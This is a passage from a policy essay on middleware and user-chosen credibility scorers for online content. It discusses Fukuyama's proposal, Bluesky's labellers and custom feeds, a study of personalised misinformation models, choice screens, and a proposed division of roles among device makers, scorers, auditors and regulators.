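Fukuyama's alternative dates from 2020, when he led a Stanford working group on the power of the big platforms. The group worried that a few companies could amplify some political voices and silence others. In its *Report of the Working Group on Platform Scale*, it proposed middleware, software that would "add an editorial layer between the dominant internet platforms and consumers". One person might choose a newspaper's fact-checks, and another a filter run by a church. In an interview with ProMarket (2020), Fukuyama explained why he preferred middleware to antitrust remedies. He later wrote that even breaking up Facebook or Google would probably fail, because network effects (people join the service that everyone else uses) favour a single large company.

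Several critics replied that middleware wouldn't stop the spread of hate speech and conspiracy theories and might increase it. Fukuyama answered that using public or private power to suppress legal speech is illegitimate, however harmful the speech. He asked people who trusted the platforms to imagine a media tycoon in charge of Twitter, which Elon Musk bought the following year.

By then the group had scaled its idea down. The most ambitious version of middleware would have replaced the whole interface of Facebook or Google. Fukuyama came to think that only a lighter version, which adds labels to what the platform already shows, was politically feasible. He gave NewsGuard's browser plug-in as an example. Credibility scores from a provider the user picks are this lighter kind of middleware.

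Labels are also easier to provide than a new feed. *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware* (Hogg, DiResta and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a service replacing X's ranking would have to choose from perhaps 500 million posts a day. A labeller only has to handle the posts the platform has already picked for a user. On a phone, the chosen scorer could be a list or a small model that the operating system checks when a page opens. Users could switch scorers as easily as they now switch keyboards.

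A service that gives users more control still depends on the platform's permission. Twitter once let users export and share lists of people they had blocked, and a service called Block Together depended on this. It closed after Twitter withdrew the feature. Another service, Block Party, which let people mute accounts in bulk, changed its business after Twitter began charging for access to its data.

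Support for user choice crosses party lines. Shellenberger (2023), in *AI For The People*, told a US Senate committee that users should control the AI that filters online content. He is a writer who accuses federal agencies of organising censorship through contractors and universities. He wanted Congress to require platforms to let users moderate their own content in exchange for Section 230 immunity. He also wanted the government to use its purchasing power to give users transparent filters. He thought people should have to choose a filter themselves, because that would make them think about what they read.

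Shellenberger's plan makes it harder to find out which filters work. He opposed giving government-certified researchers access to the platforms' algorithms because he expected them to use that access to demand censorship. That fear is understandable after the fights over NewsGuard, where each side accused the other of using government power. But users can't tell a careful filter from a dishonest one by using it, so somebody outside the company has to test it.

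### What happened on Bluesky

Bluesky has tried this system with millions of users. Any account can become a labeller by publishing its labels and their definitions. The labeller then reads the public stream of posts and marks some of them. For each label, a subscriber chooses whether to hide marked posts, put a warning in front of them or just show a badge.

Balduf and colleagues (2024) counted 62 labellers on Bluesky by 1 May 2024. Within two months of Bluesky opening the labelling system to outsiders, community labellers were issuing most of the labels.

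Bluesky's custom feeds, which apply the same idea to ranking, suggest that finding users is harder. Anyone can write a feed, and anyone else can subscribe to it. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) analysed 88,302 feeds, using likes as the public measure of popularity. The median feed had three likes, and only 0.2%, fewer than 200 feeds, had more than 1,000. Their makers are unpaid hobbyists who get little information about how others use their feeds. Hogg and colleagues report that some teams of volunteer labellers couldn't keep up with requests and that others disbanded after disagreements. If a phone offered a scorer run by volunteers, it might shut down in the week before an election.

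Bluesky also runs labellers that users cannot switch off. To comply with national law, it applies them to anyone who connects from Germany, India, Turkey, Russia or Brazil. Singh and colleagues found that the German labeller had issued only 68 labels, the Turkish one 31, the Brazilian one 16 and the other two none. Still, these labellers show that a government can demand compulsory labelling even in a system designed around choice.

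People have little say over the labels applied to them. Willison describes a labeller that marks users who went to private schools, including those who had scholarships, and some of them objected. He thinks this isn't very different from a separate web page about the same people, since only subscribers see the labels. The comparison is reasonable for a small hobby project but would be much weaker if a phone maker listed the labeller on its setup screen.

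### A model that learns from one person

A user could also do without a provider. Jahanbakhsh, Katsis and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Use of Personalized AI for Identifying Misinformation on Social Media*, built a model that learns from one person's judgements and predicts how that person would judge other posts. Each participant trained it by rating 26 tweets about Covid-19 as accurate or inaccurate. They rated another 26 while one copy of the model made hidden predictions, and a final 26 with a second copy's predictions visible. Both copies kept learning from the new ratings.

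Among the 50 people in this analysis, the user and the model agreed on 65.6% of tweets when the predictions were hidden and 74.7% when they were visible, a difference of about two tweets in 26. Practice or tiredness may explain some of this gap, since everyone saw the predictions last. The predictions' influence grew over time but disappeared when people gave reasons for their ratings.

A personal model learns only what its user already believes, and this is a bigger problem than its influence. It repeats the user's mistakes and makes them look like an independent judgment. Many participants liked the idea of a first filter for blatant falsehoods, but one worried that the AI would cater to what felt right and added, "I would prefer the truth". In the port town, a personal model might mark the *Gazette* unreliable for readers who had always disliked it and leave it unmarked for readers who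 liked it. The editor couldn't see these labels or appeal them to anyone.

It may be better to personalise the explanation but keep the same verdict for everyone. In an experiment reported in *MisinfoEval* (2024), people identified misinformation more accurately with AI explanations that suited them than with poorly matched ones. The *Gazette*'s supporters and critics could both see that the county had confirmed the move, with reasons suited to each group.

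### Defaults, flattery and privacy

Most people keep the settings they are given. Since March 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act has required Apple and Google to show phone users a choice screen for browsers. Some of the best evidence on such screens comes from a study of search engines, *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), by Allcott, Castillo and colleagues. They found that making Google users choose a search engine raised Bing's market share by only 1.1 percentage points. But 33% of people who were paid to try Bing for two weeks wanted to keep it, and many people whose default was changed to Bing never changed it back.

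These results suggest that people shown a screen of mostly unfamiliar scorers would usually pick the name they recognised, and that a trial period would teach them more. The default for people who don't choose may matter more than the screen. The phone could show them no score or assign them a scorer at random. With five scorers, random assignment would limit one scorer's mistake to about 2,000 of the *Gazette*'s readers. Neighbours comparing phones might also notice that their labels disagreed.

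A second objection is that people will choose a scorer that confirms their opinions. Hogg and colleagues note that a central platform's labels reach every user, while middleware labels reach only people who opt in. This could be a loss, because the warnings in Martel and Rand's experiments worked even on people who distrusted fact-checkers, and few of those people would pick a fact-checker from a menu.

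The disagreement extends beyond labels to whether user control can solve the problem. At a Columbia University debate in April 2026, the law professor Olivier Sylvain said that relying on the user as a solution "doubles down on the problem we have now", because platforms know so much more than their users. Tyler (2026) reports in *A Conversation on Middleware and User Control* that even Ethan Zuckerman, who supports middleware, called it "a partial, incomplete, imperfect solution".

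Hogg and colleagues suggest minimum standards, warnings about poor providers and exclusion for the worst, but they admit that it is still unclear who should decide. Published test results would leave less to anyone's discretion. An auditor could run every scorer on the same claims and report its errors separately for claims that help each political side. A scorer that passes 40% of the false claims that help one side and 5% of those that help the other favors the first side, and the setup screen could show both numbers.

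The third objection is that the scorer sees what its users read. Hogg and colleagues describe a way for social networks to run the provider's software on their own servers, so the provider never receives anyone's data. A phone could do the same more simply by running the scorer in a sealed area with no internet connection. This works for lists and small models, but a scorer that searches the web has to send some data off the phone.

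Sealing would also help protect private messages, since a friend who sends a link hasn't agreed to let an unknown company read it. The phone maker could also learn something about a user's politics from the choice of a partisan scorer, so that setting should stay on the phone.

### The five compared

The table separates the two kinds of user control because they differ so much. The entries are judgements based on the evidence so far, not measurements.

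| Who controls the score | Accuracy | Exposure to capture | Right of appeal | Privacy | Likely uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device maker | Well funded, but everyone sees the same mistakes | High, with one company to pressure | Whatever the company offers | Good if scoring stays on the phone | Nearly everyone |
| Public body | Better at checking procedures than news | High, and users can't leave | Strong but usually slow | Depends on its rules | Nearly everyone, if the law requires it |
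| Competing raters | Good on large sites, patchy on small ones | Medium, through owners and big clients | Good at the careful ones | Good for lists, worse for online tools | Low unless built in |
| Crowd | Good when both sides take part, but slow | Medium, through organised voting | Weak, since nobody is in charge | Good for readers | High on one platform, untested elsewhere |
| User, through a chosen provider | Varies by provider | Low for the system as a whole | A separate appeal to each provider | Good if sealed on the phone | Low without a prompt |
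| User, through a personal model | No better than the user's own judgement | Very low | None | Best | Very low |

The last column largely explains the column on capture. A score is worth capturing because many people see it, so the arrangements that reach everybody are also the most tempting targets. Any single controller would have this problem, which is the main reason to divide control.

### Dividing the job

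Web browsers already divide up a similar job. Organisations called certificate authorities confirm that a secure site controls its web address. Outside auditors check the authorities, and each browser maker decides which authorities to trust. Hogg and colleagues mention this system as one possible model for middleware. Bluesky has done something similar with accounts. According to heise online's *Bluesky*, "Trusted Verifiers" such as newsrooms and universities confirm who is genuine so that the company doesn't have to do all the checking itself.

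For credibility scores, the division might look like this:

| Job | Who does it | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Build the space for labels and the choice screen | Device maker | Put its own scorer first or change a score |
| Score sites and claims | Several outside scorers | Collect reading histories |
| Test the scorers and publish their errors | Independent auditors | Work for a scorer they test |
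| Decide appeals | An outside panel | Take pay that depends on the result |
| Keep access open to every qualified scorer | Public regulator | Judge whether any score is right |

The regulator's job is narrow because rules on access are the most likely to survive a free-speech challenge and the hardest for an official with a grudge to abuse. Scorers would qualify by publishing their criteria, joining the tests and answering appeals, and nobody would have to approve their opinions. This wouldn't satisfy Shellenberger, but auditors would see test results rather than anyone's feed, and rival auditors could repeat their tests.

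Payment for scorers is harder to arrange. Bluesky's experience suggests that volunteers can't do the work on their own. Fukuyama's group thought that regulation would have to make platforms share advertising revenue with middleware providers. If each scorer earned money for every user who picked it, scorers would gain by telling users what they want to hear. A flat fee for each qualified scorer avoids that, but it makes the phone maker their biggest client and gives them a reason to please it. An industry-wide fund, paid for by device makers and distributed by an independent board, would weaken both incentives, but it would be another institution to protect from capture.

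A divided system can also leave nobody responsible, because the phone maker can blame the scorer and the scorer can blame the list it bought. To prevent this, every label should name its scorer, and the phone maker should run a single address for complaints and forward each one to whoever has to answer it.

Suppose the port town's phones work this way, with five equally popular scorers, two of which use the list that is out of date on the *Gazette*. About 4,000 of the 10,000 readers see the warning. Both scorers send the editor an automatic message, and she answers them with a single reply containing the redirect from the old web address and the county's notice. Both labels change to "disputed" that afternoon. One scorer corrects its rating overnight. The other misses its deadline, so its label comes off two days later, still three days before the vote. The phones that showed the warning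 then display a notice that it was wrong. Anyone who ignores the notice may still go to the old polling station, so the county will need to put a sign on the door there.
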